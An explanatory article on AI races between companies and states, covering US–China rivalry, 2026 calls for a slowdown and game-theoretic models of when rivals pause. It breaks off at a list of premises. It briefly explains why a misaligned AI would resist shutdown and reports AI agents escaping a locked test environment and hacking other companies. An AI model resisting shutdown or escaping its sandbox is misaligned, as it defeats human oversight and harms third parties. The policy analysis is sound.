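# Ending an AI race: coalitions, unilateral stabilisation and whether a winner could act safely

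## What an AI race is and the ways it could end

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states hurry to build more powerful artificial intelligence because each fears that another will do so first. Writers on AI policy call it a racing dynamic when that fear leads developers to speed up or to cut their work on safety. They worry most about the cuts to safety work, because a rushed AI system, if it is capable enough, could do damage that nobody can undo.

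The usual goal of an AI race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI research is itself cognitive work. Once each generation of AI helps to build the next, progress may become very fast, which is called an intelligence explosion. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Writing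 code is only part of research, though, and sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

Alignment is the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and a capable system often finds an unintended way to get the reward. Two systems with different goals can also behave identically in training and differently afterwards. If alignment fails badly enough, the result is loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. This does not require malice, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot pursue the goal once it is off.

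A simple example shows how fear of a rival leads to less testing. Suppose two companies are building competing systems, and thorough safety testing takes six months. Company A will finish its system at the start of January and company B at the start of April. If both test thoroughly, A releases in July and B in October, so A keeps its three-month lead. But A doesn't know whether B will test. If B skips its tests, it will release in April, ahead of A's safer product. So A cuts its testing to ten weeks and releases in March. B had meant to test properly, but now that A's product is on sale before its own is finished, it drops most of its tests too. Neither company was reckless, and both would have preferred that both test for six months, but A guessed wrongly about what B would do.

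A race reduces the time available for testing. Rendall and colleagues expect it to also draw money and people away from safety research, make the racers more secretive, and make it harder for them to work together on shared problems.

### Companies and states

Companies race each other for customers, investors and staff. States race for military and economic strength, and some strategists fear that the first to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to overpower all the others. A government can bind every company on its territory with one law, so that no company loses by obeying, but no higher authority can do the same for the United States and China.

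There is little doubt that the companies are racing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed entirely on this point and added that Anthropic was winning.

The race between states is the standard argument against regulating the companies. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing, with the warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which a Republican and a Democrat both spoke of beating China, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, also argued in September 2026 that a moratorium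 would lose America its edge over China. If this argument is right, governments cannot use regulation, the obvious remedy, to end the race between companies, so it matters whether the race between states is real.

### Whether the United States and China are racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues against the strong version of the race story, in which China is sprinting for superintelligence to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a longer passage, reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he reasons that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that many of those who promote the story profit from it through investments and permissive regulation. He writes that the race to AGI that does exist is between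 companies, most of them American.

His co-author Yi-Ling Liu set out the history, and what China has published and done, in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). American alarm dates from 2017, when China's State Council announced that China meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Altman told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about using AI in industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 has a single cautious phrase about exploring paths towards general AI. Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute (the specialised chips and processing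 used to train and run AI), as a state-led drive for AGI would require. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

China's plans are better evidence of what it wants than its spending is. Spending depends at least as much on what China can do, and Liu reports that Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less capital to spend. China may therefore be trying to win even if its companies spend less.

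Official Chinese publications differ in how they describe AI. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party periodical 红旗文稿, treats AI as a tool of production and dismisses talk of a new kind of mind. It also calls for China to move from following to leading. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published a much darker article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* by Qing Yuan (2026). It warned that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations, and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (Thibodeau, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, believes no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the subject. Thibodeau also cautions that some readers may see the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and that Qing Yuan did not call for slowing down.

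There is better evidence of racing in two other places, one of which is the army. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, a commentary from the military press, Zhang Xicheng (2026) compared preparing for AI-driven warfare to a quiz won by whoever buzzes first, and wrote that China has no choice but to strive to be first. But Zhang was writing about drones, targeting and command systems, and a country can race for those without racing for superintelligence.

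Evidence that China is racing also comes from its companies. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, describes intensifying competition between models and a narrowing gap with the United States, and points to Kimi K3, a Chinese model of July 2026 that came fourth of 189 in one independent ranking. Thibodeau found Chinese lab leaders talking openly about AI that improves itself, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Thibodeau's impression is that these companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Liu's article says little about this evidence, which weakens the claim that only Americans are racing, at least among companies.

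American rhetoric openly favours a race, but policy has been less consistent. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 bore the tagline "Winning the Race". Under President Biden, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips from October 2022. The Trump administration then let Nvidia, the leading chip designer, resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that this decision dismayed Washington's security experts. The administration later allowed exports of the much more capable H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture either.

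That inference holds for only one kind of race. David Sacks, as the White House's lead adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and someone with that goal has good reason to sell chips to China. Loosening the export controls is therefore evidence against a US sprint for AGI, but not against rivalry in general. Beijing doesn't see much loosening either, and Qing Yuan complained of round after round of unilateral export controls.

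The evidence supports a hard rivalry over markets, chips and weapons, and a contest between companies in both countries to build more general systems. It does not show a Chinese state programme aimed at superintelligence, though a secret programme would leave little public trace, and Rendall and colleagues limit their own claim to how China behaves in public. Even without such a programme, mistaken beliefs could drive a race. Paraná (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an essay in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, observes that acceleration looks rational to both sides if each assumes that restraint would merely let the other move ahead. In the example above, the tests disappeared even though company A was wrong about company B.

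### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Researchers had discussed these matters for years before 2026, when the people building AI systems began to say publicly that they wanted to be able to slow down but could not do it alone.

In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June the company became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies.

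A week later employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools that would let the world slow automated AI development if it had to, but they did not ask for a pause. They said the tools were needed because each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). On 4 September the state legislators behind three American AI safety laws went further. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the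 companies to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities," he wrote, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026), in the *New York Times*, reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed within hours. Heads of competing companies do not often ask for their own industry to slow down. However, they did not simply slow their own companies, which is what one would expect if they believed that any company slowing down alone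 would lose.

Neither government took up the call. President Trump said that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Beijing dismissed the American calls to slow down even though China's minister of state security had just published an essay on six principal risks of AI, including a threat to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Amodei's essay had given Beijing a reason to refuse, because it also asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips and no chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the Chinese government's response to that request. Chinese experts whom Qi (2026) interviewed for *US AI ‘slow down vs no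 moratorium’ is not real conflict* thought that both camps in the American debate wanted to contain China. The two governments did agree that autumn to hold formal talks on AI, and the companies returned with more detailed proposals in November.

### Four ways it could go

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sorts the possible futures into four scenarios. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that thinks the present course of AI development will probably cause human extinction.

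Barnett and Scher favour a halt to frontier AI development. Countries would first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI development and stop it on demand. They would later use it to suspend frontier development until researchers could justify confidence that it was safe to resume, which might take decades.

In a US national project, the government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to take control of AI development everywhere. To succeed, the government must keep its lead, avoid a war, avoid building a misaligned system, turn better AI into power over everyone else, and keep its own leaders from seizing that power. Failure at any of these could be disastrous.

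The light-touch scenario is roughly the present arrangement, in which private companies lead and governments interfere little. It is more a continuation of the race than an end to it. Barnett and Scher do not expect it to last, since governments will want more say as AI becomes more important to the military and the economy.

States can slow each other down by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. This requires each project's security to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI, but weak enough for rival states to see what is going on inside and interfere with it.

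Barnett and Scher rated each scenario on four dangers. Lock-in here means harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

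These ratings are judgements, and they depend in part on Barnett and Scher's assumption that building superintelligence soon would lead to loss of control by default. A reader who expects alignment to go well would rate the national project less harshly. The ratings for a halt also seem to assume that the halt holds. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but the risk columns don't reflect that difficulty. A halt that half the world ignored would surely score worse.

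The four scenarios also leave out some possibilities. A group of allied democracies might lead together and offer terms to everyone else, which is neither a purely American project nor an agreement between rivals. A single company might try to end the race with its own AI before any government acted. And one scenario can turn into another. Barnett and Scher, for example, ask how mutual threats might give way to a verified agreement.

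Any plan for ending an AI race must meet three conditions. First, it must stop the race. A plan that slows only the companies in one country may just change who is in front. Second, it must avoid catastrophe on the way. A national project that ended the race by winning it would not help if the winner had skipped safety tests or started a war to win. Third, it must give others a reason to accept it. People who can refuse a plan, or secretly cheat on it, need to get something better from it than they would from racing. In an essay in September, Amodei offered Beijing slower frontier development and fewer chips, and Beijing rejected the offer within two days.

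## When rivals have reason to race and when they have reason to stop

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a rival would do better by slowing down than by racing. A theorist writes down what each side gets from every combination of choices, then looks for a combination in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Such a combination, called a Nash equilibrium, is stable but not necessarily good for anyone.

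### Prisoner's dilemma, trust dilemma and preemption

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on an online forum in 2026, argues that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only if AI is fairly safe. People who think the race is unstoppable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would rather that neither raced.

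Suppose that two sides, A and B, can each pause or race for superintelligence. If both pause, each gets 0. If one side wins the race and keeps control of its AI, it gains 10 and the other side loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. But the winner may lose control of its AI, and then both sides get −90. With a 5% risk of that, a side that races alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. In this table the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

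| Risk of losing control: 5% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B races, A gets −4.5 by racing and −14 by pausing. A therefore races either way, and so does B, so each gets −4.5 when each would have got 0 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are different if the risk is 20%.

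| Risk of losing control: 20% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now a side that breaks a joint pause loses 10, so neither has a reason to break it. But if A expects B to race, A still does better by racing, because −18 is better than −26. This is a trust dilemma, a game in which both sides prefer joint restraint but each races if it expects the other to race. Many writers call it a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also classify the contest for superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer.

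If losing control is *k* times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when the risk of losing control reaches 1/(1 + *k*). Here *k* is 9, so the threshold is 10%. The essay quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. He would be right only if doom were no worse than winning is good.

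A trust dilemma can still end in a race through preemption, where one side races because it fears that its rival will otherwise get there first. In the second table, A should race if it thinks B is more than about 56% likely to race. At a risk of 12%, just past the changeover, that threshold is only 19%. The essay is correct that the fear of losing never turns a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, but the fear does make trust more fragile. If the penalty for losing were 50 instead of 10 in the second table, the threshold would fall from about 56% to 29%. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in this position, which it calls the "suicide region", because both know that the technology is unsafe but each fears the other's success more.

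### How numbers, hostility and knowledge change the risk

In those tables, the risk of racing was the same for everyone. In practice, developers partly choose this risk by deciding how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the founding model of AI races, which centres on that decision.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. A team gets 1 for its own success and 1 − *e* for a rival's, where *e* stands for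 enmity. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When μ is small, the teams have nearly equal ability and the one that skimps most on safety wins. As μ approaches 0, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions at all. When μ is large, ability matters more and cutting corners helps less. With μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

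| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, because a team that minds a rival's success less has less reason to take risks. More teams usually make it more dangerous. A team's carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and with five teams it probably won't, so it gives up little by cutting safety. But more teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and μ is large, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

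In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a critical number, the firms keep racing even though each expects the arrival of AGI to do it more harm than good.

Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised by the effect of what teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. When every team knows everything, the leader considers only the runner-up and sets its safety level at the gap between them divided by *e*. If the gap is tiny, the leader takes almost no precautions.

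This depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may then find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes winning much more likely. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races it is safer, because cutting corners gives too little advantage to justify the risk.

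Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with history. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about missiles they did not have, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Secrecy had made that race worse. In the space race, the Soviet Union openly demonstrated its capability by launching Sputnik. The United States, a close second, sped up a delayed programme and launched a satellite within four months. These examples don't test the model, because there is only one for each combination of openness and distance between rivals.

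The atomic bomb is a closer parallel to AI, because some of its builders feared the first test might ignite the atmosphere. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides still published their results. Once the estimates narrowed, the United States could forecast how long the work would take, and it put far more money into speed than into safety. If AI developers become similarly sure of the route to superintelligence, they too may treat the race as more decisive.

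### When a pause serves both sides

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster is never worse than victory by the most hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and asked when two purely self-interested states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either pauses or races, and the better choice depends on five quantities.

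| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard, with 0 for parity |
| W | Winner's advantage: from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all) |
| C | Cost of losing control of superintelligence, compared with the value of a safe win |
| σ | Technological uncertainty: when it is low, a small lead nearly settles who wins |
| s | Safety level: 1 for a state that pauses, 0.85 for one that races |

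Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner who races has a 15% chance of losing control. They based this figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disaster on such a scale. The figure is a judgement, and the results change with it.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where exp is the exponential function. The laggard wins with probability 1 − P. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ, which multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B). A safe winner gets 1, the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, and if the winner loses control both get −C. Writing s₁ for a state's own safety level and s₂ for its rival's, its expected payoff is:

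Pr(it wins) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + Pr(it loses) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

Each state compares its payoffs from pausing and racing, first if its rival pauses and then if its rival races. Solving for C gives four thresholds. P is the frontrunner's probability in every row.

| State | If its rival | It pauses when C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1 |
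| Frontrunner | races | sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 |
| Laggard | pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × P − 1 |
| Laggard | races | sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × P − 1 |

The thresholds divide the possible situations into four "worlds". In harmony, the only stable outcome is that both pause. In the trust world, joint pausing and joint racing are both stable, as in the trust dilemma above. In subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race. The prisoner's dilemma is one case of preemption, but there are others.

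When s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and W = 1, the race is winner-takes-all and a small lead matters a lot. B is then 1.5, and racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5. The table below gives the thresholds for C, with a last column for a smaller prize.

| | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.2 | Δ = 0.2, W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner, rival pauses | 1.59 | 0.39 | below 0 | below 0 |
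| Frontrunner, rival races | 8.86 | 4.31 | 1.35 | 0.18 |
| Laggard, rival pauses | 1.59 | 2.79 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Laggard, rival races | 8.86 | 13.42 | 16.38 | 7.69 |

At parity, both states race if C is below about 1.6, and both pause if it is above about 8.9. In between, the outcome depends on trust. Since the loser of a safe race gets 0, C measures how much worse catastrophe is than defeat. A government will race if it thinks domination by its rival is nearly as bad as extinction, because its C is then close to 0. If it thinks the drop from defeat to extinction is ten times the drop from victory to defeat, its C is 10, and it will pause even if its rival does not.

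At Δ = 0.2 the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. It pauses even against a racing rival once C passes about 1.35, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. When the frontrunner pauses, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning if it pauses too and a 38% chance if it races, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. The laggard's last threshold, 16.38, has no effect at this distance because the frontrunner already pauses at much lower values of C.

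Below 1.35 the frontrunner races as well, though not because it wants to. With C = 1 and Δ = 0.2, the payoffs (multiplied by 100, the frontrunner's first) are:

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses | 88, 12 | 57, 26 |
| Frontrunner races | 68, −12 | 60, −5 |

The frontrunner would keep to a joint pause, which gives it a payoff of 88, but the laggard gains by racing whatever the frontrunner does. So the frontrunner races too, and its payoff is 60. This is preemption rather than a prisoner's dilemma, since the frontrunner races only because it expects the laggard to.

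A big lead does not by itself make the laggard stop. Going from parity to Δ = 0.2 raises the laggard's threshold from 1.6 to 3.6, because a state that is likely to lose anyway has little to lose by racing. The threshold keeps rising as the lead grows, towards about 4.2. The lead does make the laggard's racing less dangerous for everyone else. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If only the laggard races at Δ = 0.2, the chance is 38% of 15%, or about 6%, and it falls further as the gap widens.

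A smaller prize for winning works better. If the loser of a safe race still got half of what the winner got (W = 0.5), the laggard at Δ = 0.2 would stop at a C of about 1.3 instead of 3.6. More uncertainty also helps, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds at parity from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Hostility matters in a similar way in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, where a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report from the same work that a wider gap makes a race safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when it is high.

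When both states pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, they are still racing, only more slowly and without any risk. Their chances of winning still add up to one, so one of them eventually builds superintelligence, whereas nobody would win during a real moratorium. In the forum essay, a joint pause leaves everything as it was, so a state that trusts its rival has nothing to fear from pausing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard at Δ = 0.2 loses 88% of the time under a joint pause, which gives it a strong reason to cheat. A laggard might therefore accept a moratorium that froze the contest more readily than these thresholds suggest. The thresholds would be a better guide to a moratorium that only slowed everybody down, because the laggard would stay behind.

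### Whether one side's restraint does any good

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, use a simpler model. Two equally matched countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. A country that stays at baseline against an accelerating rival comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

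(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*

and a trust dilemma if *c* is the larger. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. If A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so neither country has a reason to break a joint baseline once the shared cost exceeds 2.4.

Abraham and colleagues agree with Roussel and colleagues that restraint is easier when the gap between first and second place is smaller or the danger is greater. They disagree about whether a country will ever pause when its rival is already racing. In Abraham and colleagues' RAND model, it always races too, however great the danger (*c*). In Roussel and colleagues' model, it pauses if the danger (C) is great enough. The results differ because Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries face the full danger as soon as either accelerates, so one country's caution makes nobody safer. Roussel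 and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions affect the danger, and a careful country may still win. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends partly on whether a careful winner could stop a careless loser from building something dangerous later.

### Races that take time

In both models, each state chooses once and cannot revise its choice. Real developers watch each other and change course, and Roussel and colleagues list the one-time choice first among the simplifications they would like to remove.

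Abraham and colleagues also have a version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Both cautious and fast programmes earn something in the meantime. If AGI still seems far off, those interim earnings matter more than the final prize. Two countries can then keep each other at baseline if each threatens to accelerate permanently should the other accelerate even once, provided that they earn more when both are cautious than when both race. As AGI gets closer, the final prize matters more, and if it is large enough, the temptation to accelerate grows.

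*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until they choose to stop for good. Every advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond the point where the extra profit from getting slightly ahead of a stopped rival no longer makes up for the extra risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, the first to stop falls behind while it waits for its rival to notice. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

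Doubts about the rival have much the same effect. If each firm thinks the other may be a reckless type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster, and when it is high, endless racing becomes very unlikely. Faster detection does not always help, because at moderate trust it can tempt each firm to keep racing until the other stops.

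In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and the danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of it. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year at full speed, and safety research can keep up with AI development at half that speed. Each firm then gives up about five percentage points of growth a year by staying level with safety research. If racing carries a steady risk of disaster of more than about 5% a year, both earn more by holding back together. They may still fail to do so, because over a middle range of risk both racing and holding back are equilibria. The racing equilibrium disappears only at high risk. Holding back also becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities until release, since a firm that speeds up can gain a bigger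 lead before its rival responds.

These results on transparency seem to contradict the founding model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which knowledge made the race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in that model choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting its precautions. In a long race, it can also see whether the rival is holding back, and hold back in return. AI development looks more like the long race, so openness about a rival's progress is probably more useful than the founding model implies, as long as the information arrives quickly.

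Repeated play does not stabilise the rivalry in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes each make the rivalry less stable when added to the model. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when the model also includes an existential risk that builds up over time and threatens both countries.

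There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up volunteers and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves earned more immediately but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. That chance could reach at most 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had expected less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. In their fullest statistical analysis, a player's odds of choosing an unsafe move nearly doubled after the opponent made one.

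Fernández Domingos and Han have weaker evidence for the claim in their title. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for players' first moves. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their planned tests had failed. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risks, so nobody in the experiment had to fear a disaster caused by someone else, which is what gives rivals in AI a reason to stop together.

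### Divided players, different fears and a second winner

Neither a country nor a company is a single player. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a safer future. A company that maximises profit counts only its own lost earnings as the cost of a disaster, so its C is much lower than the public's. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms which cared about the wider losses would hold back more readily. Personal motives can also encourage racing. One reader of the forum essay observed that, for an individual decision-maker, getting superintelligence soon might mean living more or less for ever instead of dying of old age.

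The thresholds also assume that both states agree on C and know that they agree. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race, and one puts C at 1 and the other at 5. The first races whatever the other does, because its C is below 1.6. The second would have kept to a joint pause, but once the first races, it races too, because its C is below 8.9. One unconcerned government is therefore enough to start the race, and when there are many racers, the one least worried about the danger determines how fast the others go. This is a version of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

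Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. These events show that concern has spread, but not that any government now considers catastrophe several times worse than defeat. Neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the call for a slowdown in September 2026.

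The race might also continue after somebody has won it. Emery-Xu and colleagues looked at what happens when the danger depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. If the two count equally and enmity is high (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), states that do not know their own capabilities cut their precautions by up to 45%, because each state's precautions now only partly determine the risk of disaster. But danger from the loser's AI can also be a reason not to race at all. The forum essay's author notes in a reply to readers that, if the loser's AI could cause doom too, joint pausing could become the only equilibrium at high levels of risk, because every extra racer adds to the danger.

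Being second may even have advantages, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues say their model leaves out. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a first-mover advantage can push companies to release AI too early, but that companies may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. If a laggard could catch up within months by learning from the frontrunner, W would be small and even a hostile laggard would have less reason to gamble. If the first state to build superintelligence could hold all others back permanently, W would be close to 1, and a laggard would keep racing unless it thought catastrophe several times worse than defeat.

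## Whether a lead in AI can become lasting dominance

The winner of an AI race could most easily hold its rivals back for good if it had a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), for advantages great enough to let their holder "achieve complete world domination". The holder need not use them. A leader in AI might also reach several other positions, most of them much weaker:

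| Position | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Market lead | Its holder sells better AI than its competitors, who can still build their own |
| Military superiority | Its holder would probably win a war, perhaps at a terrible cost |
| Hegemony | Its holder sets most of the rules, but other states keep the power to resist |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Its holder could overpower all others if it chose |
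| Singleton | One decision-making body at the top of the world can prevent any threat to its supremacy |

*Singleton* is also Bostrom's term. A state could use a decisive strategic advantage to make itself a singleton, but a world government founded by treaty would be one too.

Being much stronger than an opponent is often not enough to control it. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far more powerful than any of its opponents. The gap between the United States and China is much smaller.

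The argument that a lead in AI becomes lasting dominance has five premises:

1. One side has a lead.
2. Automated research widens it.
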